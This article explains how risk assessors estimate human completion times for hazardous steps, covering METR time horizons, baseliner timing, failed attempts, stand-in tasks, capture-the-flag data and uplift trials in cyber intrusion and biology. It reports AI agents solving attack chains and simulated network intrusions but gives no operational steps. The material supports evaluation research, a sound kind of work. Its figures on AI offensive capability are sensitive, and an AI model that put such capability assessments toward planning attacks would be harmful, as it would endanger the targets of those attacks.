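# Estimating how long hazardous tasks take when no one can ethically be timed doing them

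## Why some task durations have to be estimated

A task's human duration is the time a skilled person needs to complete it. People who assess the risks of AI systems use these durations to measure difficulty, and compare them with the length of task that a given system can finish. For ordinary software work, an evaluator can hire someone and time them. Nobody can ethically time a person building a weapon or breaking into a stranger's network, so evaluators have to estimate those durations by timing harmless work that makes similar demands, asking experts for their judgment, or both.

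Suppose an assessor is doing threat modelling, which means studying how an AI system could help someone cause mass harm. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) lists three threat models that are common among the major AI developers: help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research. The assessor has broken one route to harm into a dozen steps, and she knows from a published figure that the AI system succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person four hours. If she knew that one step takes a person forty minutes and another takes three weeks, she could begin to say which steps the system might take over. But she doesn't know how long the steps take a person, and for several of them she cannot ethically find out by timing someone.

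### Human time as a measure of difficulty

The four-hour figure is a *time horizon*, the task length, measured by how long a person takes, at which a fitted curve predicts that an AI system will succeed at a stated rate, usually 50% or 80%. METR, a research nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, developed the measure, and *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) sets out the method. A time horizon describes how hard a task is rather than how long the AI runs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

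Hours are easy to understand, and one scale can cover everything from picking a file out of a list to a full day of engineering. They also roughly track how hard tasks are for AI systems. Across the models that Kwa and colleagues tested, success fell as human time rose, and the logarithm of human time accounted for about 80% of the variation in success rates. But when Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems with a more flexible curve, longer tasks were hardly any harder for the AI systems between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller advance than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

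The human times come from *baseliners*, people with relevant skill whom an evaluator times on a task in order to compare AI performance with theirs. METR's were professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average. On the longer tasks they worked in the same computing environment as the AI agents. METR recorded their screens and audio to prevent cheating, and paid bonuses for finishing and for beating other baseliners' times. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, an average that suits times which differ between people by multiples. (A different kind of person would have produced different lengths, so a duration means little until someone states whose it is.)

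With human times in hand, METR models an AI system's chance of success as

$$p_{\text{success}} = \sigma\big(\beta_{\text{agent}}\,(\log h_{\text{agent}} - \log t_{\text{task}})\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here:

- $p_{\text{success}}$ is the probability that the AI system completes the task on one attempt.
- $t_{\text{task}}$ is the human duration of the task.
- $h_{\text{agent}}$ is the system's 50% time horizon. When $t = h$ the bracket is zero and the probability is one half.
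- $\beta_{\text{agent}}$ is the slope, which sets how fast success falls away as tasks get longer.
- $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1.

METR fits $h$ and $\beta$ separately for each AI system from its record of passes and failures. The human duration $t$ goes in as a known quantity. Rewriting the formula as odds makes it easier to use:

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \left(\frac{h}{t}\right)^{\beta}$$

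An 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1, so the 80% horizon is $h\,(1/4)^{1/\beta}$, the expression METR (2026) gives in a review of its modelling assumptions. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to a $\beta$ of roughly 0.8 to 1.

With a horizon of four hours and a $\beta$ of 1, the assessor's system has an 80% chance of completing a one-hour step, 50% for a four-hour step and 20% for a sixteen-hour step. Any error in the human duration therefore changes the estimated chance. If somebody guesses sixteen hours for a step that really takes four, the assessor will put the system's chance at 20% when it is 50%. Errors of that size do happen, as METR estimates that only about 80% of its own estimates are within a factor of four of the true length.

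Even if the assessor knew exactly how long a task takes, the curve would give her only an average success rate over many tasks of that length. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and gave mixed results on the rest. The curve also depends on the kind of task used to produce it. Horizons on visual computer use are 40 to 100 times shorter than on software, according to one of the time-horizon paper's main authors, writing for METR (2026). An assessor who applies a software curve to a laboratory step is therefore assuming that the curve holds for laboratory work, and more accurate timing would not remove that assumption.

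### What stops an evaluator from timing a step

The obstacles have little to do with one another, and each leaves something different that an evaluator can still measure.

The most obvious reason is danger. Some work can injure the person doing it or people nearby, and timing it increases that risk, especially under a payment scheme like METR's that rewards speed. A trained team in a proper facility can reduce the danger, but a well-equipped team following safety procedures may not resemble the person the evaluator is worried about.

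Whether a task is illegal depends heavily on the field. In computer intrusion, it depends largely on permission, so actions that would be a crime against a stranger can be a paid service for a client who has agreed to them. International treaties ban developing and producing biological and chemical weapons, and no client can waive that ban.

Even if the work were safe and lawful, timing people on it would spread dangerous knowledge. A baseliner who completes a hazardous step learns how to do it. METR records baseliners' screens, which is sensible for programming tasks, but a recording of a successful hazardous task would give the evaluator instructions for doing it. An expert's estimate in hours reveals much less, though a table showing which steps are slow would still be of some use to someone planning harm.

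Some durations have to be estimated because the existing figures are secret. State weapons programmes and criminal groups presumably have some idea of how long their own work took, but governments classify such records and criminals hide them. Researchers could get this information without a new experiment if someone who has it cooperated, and that person may be willing to give a range of hours without describing the work itself.

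Some tasks are also too long or expensive to time, which accounts for most of the gaps in the harmless task suites that evaluators use today. METR says a task in its suite may lack a human time because no baseliner attempted it or because nobody who tried it succeeded.

Of the three dangers on Zhang's list, AI research is the one for which this last obstacle is almost the only obstacle. A month-long machine-learning project is legal and safe to time, and an evaluator with enough money could pay several people to do it.

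Network intrusion can be timed under conditions that only partly match a real attack. An evaluator can build a sandbox, a closed network that belongs to the evaluator, and time people as they attack it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, already runs AI systems through simulated networks called cyber ranges. One of them, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a small company network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the newest, which has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. People could work through such a network without harming anyone. Attacking a client's live network with permission is more realistic because the network has defenders, but professional testers, unlike real attackers, keep to limits agreed with the client and do not have to worry about arrest.

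All of these obstacles apply to weapons work. Nobody can lawfully carry out most of it from beginning to end in any setting, so an evaluator cannot time the whole project. She can time people using a lawful technique on harmless material, but adding up several such times leaves out the failed attempts, the waits for supplies, and the days spent working out what went wrong with nobody safe to ask. She therefore has to estimate at least part of a weapons project's duration, whereas for intrusion she may be able to start with a timed result and use estimates to adjust it.

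### How much current practice already rests on estimates

Estimated durations are common even in suites where every task is harmless. Kwa and colleagues had human times for 148 of the 169 tasks in METR's original suite, which took more than 800 timed attempts and 2,529 hours of work. They estimated the other 21 from the length of quality-assurance runs (trial attempts that did not follow the strict timing rules) and the recorded times of similar tasks. All 21 were among the 97 tasks from HCAST, a set of software, machine-learning and cybersecurity problems, so more than a fifth of the HCAST tasks had estimated durations.

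Most of the tasks without measured human times are long ones. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its suite to 228 tasks in a release called Time Horizon 1.1. This more than doubled the number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more, but the number of those tasks with measured human times fell by one.

| Suite | Tasks with human times | Tasks of 8 hours or more | Long tasks with human times |
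|---|---|---|---|
| METR, original (March 2025) | 148 of 169 | 14 | 6 |
| METR, Time Horizon 1.1 (January 2026) | the majority of 228 | 31 | 5 |
| AISI, narrow cyber suite (May 2026) | over a third | 6 | only a few timed attempts |

The estimated share of METR's long tasks rose from 57% to 84%, and even the times for the five timed ones may not show how long the work takes. The suite includes five problems from RE-Bench, a collection of machine-learning research tasks. RE-Bench baseliners had a fixed eight hours to get the best score they could, rather than working until they were done, and METR then set the length of every RE-Bench task at eight hours. Kwa and colleagues counted six RE-Bench tasks in the original suite, which also had six timed long tasks. If the timed long tasks are the RE-Bench tasks, as seems likely, every length above eight hours in the suite is an estimate.

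AISI relies more heavily on estimates. Its narrow cyber suite tests whether AI systems can find and exploit weaknesses in self-contained setups. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports human completion times for over a third of the tasks. Experts estimated the rest, and AISI acknowledges that these estimates could be too high or too low. The longest task in the suite is 12 hours.

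Both organisations have since moved on to harder tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, gives METR's latest results and includes an appendix on difficulty estimation and baselining. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying a story in MIT Technology Review, describes the added tasks as more open-ended, with estimated human times far beyond those of the original suite. AISI's newest result, from 1 December, measures the number of runs solved on a range, Zero Energy, which GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved in every completed run. In May, AISI had left its ranges out of its time-horizon figures because it had only two of them.

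### Why longer AI horizons mean more estimates

An evaluator can locate a system's 50% horizon only with tasks that the system sometimes fails. Once the system passes nearly everything, the data show only that the horizon is beyond the longest tasks, and any more specific estimate depends on the shape of the fitted curve. AISI reached that point in May 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview completed AISI's six longest tasks on every attempt. The same month, METR warned on its page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its task suite.

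METR (2026) concluded in its February progress report that the remedy is longer tasks, noting that the tasks behind the original calculation had mostly taken contractors eight hours or less. But human times get harder to collect as tasks grow. METR's baseliners succeeded on fewer than half their attempts at many of the longer tasks, and METR paid them for at most eight hours on each. If a task takes one working month (167 hours), half of all attempts fail, and failures last as long as successes, then collecting three successful times requires about 1,000 hours of paid work. Two and a half such tasks would take as many hours as METR spent timing people for its whole first suite. The tasks also have to keep getting longer, because the horizon of the leading systems on Time Horizon 1.1 has doubled about every 131 days since 2023.

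When a task has no measured completion time, an estimate is used instead. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) cited the reliance on estimates as one reason not to take METR's figure of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 literally; the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. In an online discussion of the measure, Alexander Barry was surprised that critics so rarely mention the tasks that have only estimates. He considers them one of the measure's most straightforward limitations and expects the problem to grow.

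Errors in estimated task times matter more when they share a direction. The LessWrong post *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried the uncertainty in human times through METR's calculation, and the confidence intervals on the horizons widened by only 14%. But a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3. METR reports a related concern from its own Tom Cunningham that if evaluators consistently misjudge long tasks in one direction, they could also misjudge how much AI progress sped up in 2025.

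The assessor therefore has to compare two uncertain numbers. She must estimate the hours for her hazardous steps, and if the AI system is strong, its time horizon is probably based on estimated hours too. If both sets of estimates are off by the same factor, the errors cancel in the ratio $h/t$. She has no particular reason to expect that, because different people made the two sets of estimates, for different kinds of work.

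## Stating exactly whose time is being estimated

If the assessor asks two experts how long a step takes, one may picture herself doing it after twenty years in the field, and the other may picture a recent graduate. Their answers could differ tenfold without the two of them disagreeing about anything. The question has a definite answer only after the assessor has fixed six things:

- how skilled the person is
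- how well the person already knows the particular system or setup
- which tools the person may use, including AI
- when the clock starts and when it stops
- whether the figure counts hours of work or time on the calendar
- what happens to attempts that fail

### Skill and familiarity

The best evidence on familiarity comes from work on METR's own software. Kwa and colleagues recorded how long the maintainers of one of METR's internal code repositories took to resolve a handful of real issues (reported faults and requested changes), then gave some of the same issues to contractors from the baseliner pool. The maintainers graded the results as they would a colleague's work, from 0 for a change that needed fundamental rework to 1 for one they could accept as is.

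In issue 1, a stage of the data analysis that drew charts crashed with a missing-file error. A maintainer fixed it in 5 minutes and a contractor in 81, both with full marks. Issue 8 was a request to change the team's bootstrapping, a way of gauging uncertainty by resampling the data. The maintainer took 20 minutes and again got full marks. The contractor took 113 minutes and scored 0.25, which meant the work still needed changes before anyone could use it. The ratio for issue 8 therefore compares a finished job with an unfinished one, and the contractor would have needed longer to reach an acceptable result.

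| Issue | Maintainer (minutes) | Contractor (minutes) | Contractor's score | Ratio | Difference (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 81 | 1 | 16.2 | 76 |
| 8 | 20 | 113 | 0.25 | 5.7 | 93 |
| 9-2 (slight variant) | 5 | 69 | 1 | 13.8 | 64 |
| 11 | 5 | 93 | 0.75 | 18.6 | 88 |

Kwa and colleagues summarise this as contractors taking 5 to 18 times as long. With only four issues, three of which took a maintainer five minutes, it would be rash to apply that multiple to longer tasks. The differences in minutes vary much less than the ratios, which suggests that most of the contractors' extra time was a fixed amount, an hour or more, spent learning their way around the repository. Some of them had to look up what its tools were. On a step that takes an insider three weeks, a newcomer might lose a few days, or months if the field is hard to learn, and four small software fixes are too little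 evidence to tell which.

The AI systems' results fitted the contractors' times better than the maintainers'. Issue 11 needed only simple comments in ten files. A maintainer did it in five minutes, compared with 93 minutes for the contractors, and the three AI systems failed it in about 30 attempts. Those failures would have been surprising if an evaluator had rated it as a five-minute task, but they were roughly what we would expect for a 93-minute task from the systems' records on other tasks.

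METR advises readers to think of a two-hour task as one that takes two hours for a new hire or a freelance contractor with little or no background in the project. An assessor who wants to compare a hazardous step with a METR time horizon needs to estimate how long the step would take that kind of person, even if the attacker she has in mind knows the system well. If she also wants to know how soon that attacker could finish, she needs a separate estimate for the attacker.

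The phrase "a skilled professional" can describe average software engineers, METR's baseliners or the best engineers, who work at different speeds. The baseliners lacked background knowledge, which lengthened their times, but Kwa and colleagues think they were also much more skilled than the average software engineer, which shortened them. According to METR, the best engineers, such as those at AI laboratories, would be faster still.

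Someone doing a task for the first time also differs from someone repeating it. Certifiers of secure chips, who judge how much effort an attack on a chip would take, treat the two durations separately. Under *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), from the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, they rate the effort of working out an attack and showing that it succeeds, then the effort of a different attacker who repeats it from a step-by-step script. Each rating covers expertise, knowledge of the product, access and equipment as well as time. The general certification method for other products does not rate the two stages separately. According to a comparison by GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry standards body, the general method awards up to 19 points for elapsed time, while the smartcard version awards up to 6 for the first attack and up to 10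 for the repeat.

In an AI risk assessment, the assessor needs two durations for a step, one for a person working it out and one for a person following good instructions, because an AI system might supply those instructions.

### Tools, the clock and the calendar

METR's suite contains human times and scores collected under different rules about AI use. Kwa and colleagues discarded HCAST attempts in which baseliners broke the rules by using AI tools. They warn that the human scores on RE-Bench may be too high because those baseliners were allowed to use AI. An expert who works with an AI assistant every day may assume its help without thinking when estimating a task's length, and the estimate will then already include some of the help that the assessor is trying to measure.

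When the clock starts and stops matters most for short tasks. For tasks lasting seconds, METR started the timer after the person had read the general instructions and stopped it when they chose an answer. For longer tasks, the recorded time included reading. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between 25% and 75% of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. A recorded ten minutes could include as little as two and a half minutes of the task itself.

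A hazardous step could start when someone decides to try it, when the supplies arrive, or when the previous step is complete. The end is also unclear, because a result that looks right to the person who made it may fail an independent check. The assessor must then say whether time spent on dead ends counts. A baseliner's recorded time for a successful attempt includes every wrong turn, whereas ENISA has chip evaluators estimate how long the minimum attack path would take, which may differ from the time they spent themselves.

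Working time and elapsed time can differ greatly. A month of work is 167 hours, but a calendar month has about 730. A step with three hours of work and a four-day wait in the middle takes 3 hours of working time and 99 hours of elapsed time. The 3-hour figure is the one to compare with an AI system's time horizon, because a horizon describes how much human labour the system can replace. Elapsed time matters when the person is working against a deadline. For example, ENISA's rules class an attack as "not practical" if nobody could finish it soon enough for the result to be useful.

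Estimating time is also harder when several people work at once. METR would count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each do one. A hazardous step made up of many independent trials may take many hours in total even though each trial is short. Published times from security competitions have this problem too, because they often give only how long the fastest team took as a whole.

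### Which average to take

Even when all of these conditions are the same, some people take several times as long as others on the same task. If someone reads unfamiliar code at half the usual speed and then takes a wrong turn that doubles the work, they need four times as long. Delays that multiply in this way tend to produce a *log-normal* distribution, in which the logarithms of the times follow a bell curve. Most people finish within a fairly narrow range, and a few take much longer. METR found that this distribution fitted the times from its repeated attempts reasonably well, with a standard deviation of 0.78 in the natural logarithm of time. About 80% of single attempts fell within a factor of three of the task's underlying length.

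To find the geometric mean, one multiplies the $n$ times together and takes the $n$th root. Times of 1, 2 and 8 hours have a geometric mean of 2.5 hours and an arithmetic mean (the ordinary average) of 3.7, because the slowest person has a stronger pull on the arithmetic mean. Kwa and colleagues chose the geometric mean because it predicted the AI systems' performance better. In a log-normal population it is also the median, the time by which half of the people have finished. The two means are related by

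$$\text{arithmetic mean} = \text{geometric mean} \times e^{s^2/2}$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of the log times. With $s = 0.78$, the arithmetic mean is 36% larger. On METR's actual data, switching to it would raise the averages by about 25%, as METR reports. The smaller figure is what one would expect from samples of this size, since with only three or four successful times per task the formula predicts a gap of 22% to 26%.

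An assessor adding up the steps of a project needs the arithmetic mean time for each step. Suppose each of twelve steps has a typical time of ten hours, with the spread that METR found. The typical times add up to 120 hours, but the average project would take about 163, because in most projects at least one step takes much longer than its typical time. An expert asked how long something "usually" takes will probably give a typical time, so the assessor also needs to know the spread to calculate the mean.

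### What to do with failed attempts

Of the 558 timed attempts on METR's two suites of longer tasks, 286 succeeded, and only those count towards task lengths. Kwa and colleagues say they left out the rest partly because working out how success depends on time for every task would take far more attempts. They also wanted to exclude failures that had nothing to do with how hard a task is for an AI system. Some baseliners lacked the right expertise, and others seemed to get bored. The payment scheme also encouraged people to guess quickly or give up early and move on to a task where they expected to earn more.

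Leaving out failures makes the recorded time too short. If the quickest four people out of ten finish and the other six run out of time, the average reflects only the quick people. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge this bias and expect it to be largest on long tasks, where failures were most common. The critique *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* makes the same point and uses METR's fitted curve to estimate a human success rate of only 22% on 16-hour tasks. That estimate needs some caution because 16 hours is twice METR's limit on paid time. METR's usual method gives the baseliners a 50% time horizon of about an hour and a half, which Kwa and colleagues consider artificially low because of the payment scheme.

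Some of the people who failed couldn't do the task and others stopped trying, but nobody knows the proportions. There is also an error in the opposite direction. METR thinks it probably overestimated the lengths of most of its longest tasks, since overestimating a task's length can put it at the top of a noisy list. The net effect on long tasks is unclear.

METR counted failures in July 2025, when it extended time horizons to other kinds of work. In METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, the adjusted duration is the total time one would expect people to spend if they were to try the task one after another until somebody succeeded. If a share $p$ of people succeed, successful attempts last $S$ hours on average and failed ones last $F$, then

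$$T = S + \frac{1-p}{p}\,F$$

The fraction $(1-p)/p$ is the average number of failures before the first success. When failures last as long as successes, the formula reduces to $S/p$. METR applied this correction to OSWorld, a set of tasks done through a computer's graphical interface. People succeeded on 72.36% of them, so METR divided every human time by 0.7236, which raised the estimates by 38%. It made a similar adjustment for two sets of competition mathematics problems, but did not adjust its own software suite because so many failures there seemed irrelevant to AI systems. METR notes that this may make its software horizons look short compared with the others.

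The adjusted duration suits an organisation that can replace a person who fails, but it's a poor estimate for someone working alone, who may lack a skill they couldn't learn however many extra hours they had.

Another approach uses failed attempts as partial information. If someone stops after eight hours without finishing, the task would have taken them more than eight hours, so the calculation uses eight hours as a lower bound. Statisticians call such a time *censored*. METR says that treating its failed attempts this way would increase its estimates of task length.

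Suppose five people try a harmless task with an eight-hour limit. Three finish, after 2, 4 and 6 hours, and two are still working when time runs out. The last column below gives the chance of success for an AI system with a four-hour horizon and a $\beta$ of 1, as in the earlier example.

| Treatment of the two unfinished attempts | Duration (hours) | AI system's predicted chance |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out and take the geometric mean | 3.6 | 52% |
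| Pretend that both people finished at 8 hours | 5.0 | 45% |
| Treat both as "more than 8 hours" and fit a log-normal curve | 6.2 | 39% |
| Expected total time until somebody succeeds | 9.3 | 30% |

The third row is the best estimate of how long a typical member of the group would need, but it assumes that the two who stopped would have progressed like anyone else still working at that point. If they were hopelessly stuck, 6.2 hours is too low. If a person leaves after ten minutes with a wrong guess, the lower bound for that person is only ten minutes, which is nearly useless.

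The first row is the right one to compare with METR's published horizons, though, because METR built those horizons from successful attempts. Using the last row instead would put the AI system's chance at 30% rather than 52%, only because the last row counts failures differently.

### A question sheet for "step X"

For a stated group of people working under stated conditions, let $G(t)$ be the share who would complete the step acceptably within $t$ hours of work. The duration of the step is the $t$ at which $G(t)$ reaches one half. If fewer than half would ever succeed, the step has no such duration, and the assessor can report only a lower bound and the share who succeed.

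A poor question for an expert would be:

> How long would it take a skilled person to do step X?

The repaired version asks for counts of people:

Respondents estimate how many of 100 hypothetical people would finish step X within 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80 hours of work if everyone kept trying for up to 80 hours. These people have about five years' professional experience in the relevant field, but none of them has done step X or used this particular setup before. Each person works alone with the field's standard equipment and published literature, without AI tools or instructions written for step X. The clock starts when the person has all the supplies and first reads the goal, and it stops when they have a result that would pass an independent check. Respondents count every hour the person spends working, including mistakes and repeated attempts, but leave out hours spent only waiting and give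 those separately. They give only numbers and do not describe how anyone would carry out the step.

The hours listed in line 5 may influence the answers, so the assessor should try the sheet with different hours. To get estimates for a person who has good instructions, she can change line 2 and send the sheet out again.

Suppose an expert estimates that, out of 100 people, 30 would finish a step within 20 hours, 50 within 40 hours and 60 by the time limit. The step's duration is 40 hours, because half of the whole group would have finished by then. Among the 60 who finish within the limit, the median is 20 hours, which is a closer match for a time horizon built on successful attempts. If the question hadn't specified which group to use, the expert could have answered either "20 hours" or "40 hours" based on the same estimates.

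## Timing harmless stand-in tasks

A *stand-in task* is a harmless task that an assessor times in place of step X. Timing it is fairly ordinary work, but inferring how long step X would take is harder, because someone who takes six hours on the stand-in might take five hours or fifty on step X.

The procedure has five steps:

1. Split the hazardous step into the skills it needs, such as finding a suitable method in the literature, doing careful work by hand, or working out why an attempt failed.
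2. Find a harmless task that needs the same skills at about the same level.
3. Time people on that task, under the conditions on the question sheet.
4. List what the real step involves that the stand-in leaves out, and what the exercise adds.
5. Adjust the timed duration for those differences, giving a low and a high figure as well as a best guess.

The result is still an estimate, because nobody has timed step X itself. People who already know the hazardous field should do the matching and keep it confidential, since a list that pairs weapons work with harmless practice tasks could help an attacker.

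### Rating how similar two tasks are

Someone who reasons from analogies can easily pick the one that supports what they already believe and then stop looking. Green and Armstrong (2004), in *Structured Analogies for Forecasting*, proposed a procedure to prevent this. An administrator writes a short, neutral description of the target situation and recruits experts, preferably at least five. Each expert first lists as many similar cases as possible, without considering how similar they are. The expert then writes down the similarities and differences, rates each case from 0 (no similarity) to 10 (high similarity), and notes which possible outcome of the target best matches what happened in that case. The administrator then applies a rule chosen in advance to turn these answers into a forecast. Green and Armstrong used the outcome of the case the expert had rated most similar.

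Structured analogies were tested on eight real conflicts, most of them disguised, including a nurses' pay dispute and a hostile takeover. Experts who relied on unaided judgment picked the right outcome 32% of the time, compared with 28% for guessing. With structured analogies, accuracy rose to 46%. It reached 60% when the expert had thought of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one, though that figure comes from only 23 forecasts.

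In 22 cases in the study, experts made a forecast that contradicted their own analogies. Those forecasts were right 25% of the time, whereas applying the rule to the same analogies would have been right 45% of the time. The assessor should therefore write down her rule before she sees any ratings. Specialists with five or more years in conflict management did slightly worse than the others, so knowing several comparable cases at first hand seems to be a better reason to recruit someone than seniority.

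Green and Armstrong didn't assign experts to the methods at random, so those who could recall several analogies may have been better forecasters. The experts also chose from three to six outcomes rather than estimating durations. The results don't show how to turn a similarity rating into hours, and a stand-in rated 8 out of 10 doesn't imply that the real step takes 10/8 as long. An assessor can use the ratings to choose a stand-in, and the written list of differences to decide what to adjust for. Rating each skill separately helps. A task that scores 9 for careful handwork and 2 for diagnosing failures may still be the best one available, but she will know that its time is likely to be a poor guide to how long the diagnosis takes.

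### Security competitions

Computer security has the largest supply of ready-made stand-ins. In a *capture-the-flag* competition, organisers hide a piece of text, the flag, behind a deliberate weakness in a system or file, and teams submit the flag to prove they have solved the challenge. Thousands of people take part for fun, and the organisers' computers record when each team succeeds.

The *first-solve time* is how long the fastest team took. Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) note in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* that several benchmarks use it as their human baseline. It is easy to collect, but it describes an unusual group. Several members of the team may have worked on the challenge at once, so one hour on the clock could be four hours of labour. The members also tend to be very practised, more like METR's maintainers than its contractors.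 In *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*, Petrov and Volkov (2025) asked top human teams how they had kept pace with AI agents in a 48-hour contest, and the players credited long experience in competitions and familiarity with the standard techniques.

First-solve times also depend on how many teams enter. Suppose that $n$ teams attempt a challenge independently, that all of them would eventually solve it, and that their times are log-normal. The fastest time is then typically

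$$t_{\text{first}} \approx t_{\text{median}} \times e^{-s\,m_n}$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of the log times and $m_n$ is the average value of the largest of $n$ draws from a standard bell curve. With METR's spread of 0.78, the fastest of 10 teams takes about 30% of the median time, the fastest of 100 takes 14%, and the fastest of 1,000 takes 8%. The same challenge therefore looks easier in a more popular competition. Open contests attract both beginners and professionals, so the real spread is probably wider and the gap larger.

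If the fastest of 100 teams solved a challenge in an hour, this formula gives a median of about seven hours. The earlier AI system, with its four-hour horizon, would have an 80% chance of completing a one-hour task but only a 36% chance of completing a seven-hour one.

Hack The Box, a company that runs capture-the-flag competitions, measures a challenge's difficulty by how long the median participant takes from first opening its files or system to submitting the flag. Petrov and Volkov used this measure to calculate a time horizon from Cyber Apocalypse, a Hack The Box competition held in March 2025 with 8,129 human teams and 18,369 players. They found that AI agents had even odds of solving challenges that took people about an hour.

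It is not entirely clear whose hour that was. The text describes it as the effort of a median participant, but the chart of the result is labeled "top 1% human teams". Petrov and Volkov also recalculated the horizon using different percentile cutoffs for expert teams. The estimates stayed within roughly the same order of magnitude, but they could still differ by a factor of several. Counting only faster teams shortens the human time for each challenge, which normally shortens the AI system's horizon even though its performance is unchanged.

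The clock keeps running while people sleep or work on another challenge, and teams averaged about two players, so elapsed time differs from one person's working time. Teams also have no solve time for challenges they never solved, and only 3,994 of the 8,129 teams solved any.

Hack The Box's *The AI Accelerated Cyber Team* reports that the median recorded solve came after 1,564 minutes (about 26 hours) in 2024 and 827 minutes (about 14 hours) in 2026. These figures mark the midpoint of all the solving activity in a competition, but an assessor could easily misread them as the time a typical challenge took. Hack The Box also warns that the challenges and competitors changed over those years.

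AI help may also have shortened recent solve times. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* describes NeuroGrid, a 72-hour contest in which about 73% of AI-assisted teams finished at least one challenge, compared with 46% of human-only teams. An assessor estimating how long an unaided person takes should use older competitions or ones that recorded AI use.

### Attack chains and live networks

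Most competition challenges test one weakness at a time, whereas an intruder has to get through several obstacles in a row. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of longer sequences that AISI commissioned and RAND, a research organisation, ran. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 participants, including novices and people with technical backgrounds, were given three complete attack chains. Half of the participants, chosen at random, had access to AI models.

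Nearly all of them failed to complete the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, the completion rate was higher with AI, by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among technical participants, but the differences between the AI and control groups were generally not statistically significant. Among those who finished a challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI than without it, and technical participants were 1.4 times faster. These ratios were not significant either, and they exclude people who didn't finish. If AI helped some slower people finish who would otherwise have failed, the ratios could understate the time it saved.

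In a follow-up, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) report that participants had eight hours. The result for the harder chains is therefore censored, meaning the assessor knows only that people like these typically take more than eight hours. They could take ten hours or several weeks. This bound does not apply to professional attackers, who might finish much sooner.

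Sperisen and colleagues gave the same challenges to Claude Code, an AI agent, running Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models. It solved each one in under an hour with little guidance, for less than $20 in total. METR's horizon for Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, so its success would be unsurprising if the harder chains take a skilled person a day, and much more surprising if they take a month. The human results don't show which is true. To find out, RAND would have had to give skilled people much more time.

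Simulated networks such as AISI's cyber ranges involve longer sequences of steps than most competition challenges, and people have to find their own way between machines. But in most of these exercises, nobody is trying to detect the intruder and respond. Sperisen and colleagues argue that evaluators now need active defenders, but warn that such tests cost more and that the results depend on how good the defenders are. Defenders also affect timing, because a person who expects an alarm may spend hours avoiding one, and may have to start again after setting one off.

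Permitted tests of live networks involve real users and security controls. Lin and colleagues paid ten security professionals $2,000 each to look for weaknesses in a university computer science network of about 8,000 machines, and asked each to spend at least ten working hours on it. Together they found 49 different confirmed weaknesses, and each person found at least one that gave administrator-level access. If an assessor defines the task as finding one weakness of that kind, the length of the engagement is an upper limit on how long the task took on that network. She can't get an exact duration because Lin and colleagues scored what people found rather than timing them to a fixed finishing point.

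The study also shows how hard it is to measure the time participants spend working. Lin and colleagues counted participants as active if they had typed within a three-minute window, and active time did not correlate with success. Some participants started an automated scan and came back later for the results, while others investigated by hand as their scans ran. The highest scorer had done a lot of scouting before receiving the official machine, and the recorded time excludes that work.

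The professionals also had to take time to document their findings as they went, which a criminal could skip. But they started with accounts on the network.

### Novices in a biology laboratory

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report the largest public test of benign laboratory work. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet plus leading AI models. Participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The materials were harmless and the tasks were kept biologically separate, so nobody made anything dangerous.

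The participants received goals but no instructions, and had to choose the right materials from an inventory that also contained irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked. The main measure was whether they completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Only 5 of the 76 people without AI (6.6%) and 4 of the 77 with AI (5.2%) did so.

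| Task | Success without AI | Success with AI | Median days to success (without AI, with AI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 78% | 82% | 3, 2 |
| Growing cells | 55% | 69% | 45, 31 |
| Assembling DNA | 18% | 16% | not reached |
| Producing a harmless virus | 12% | 18% | not reached |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% | not reached |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | not reached |

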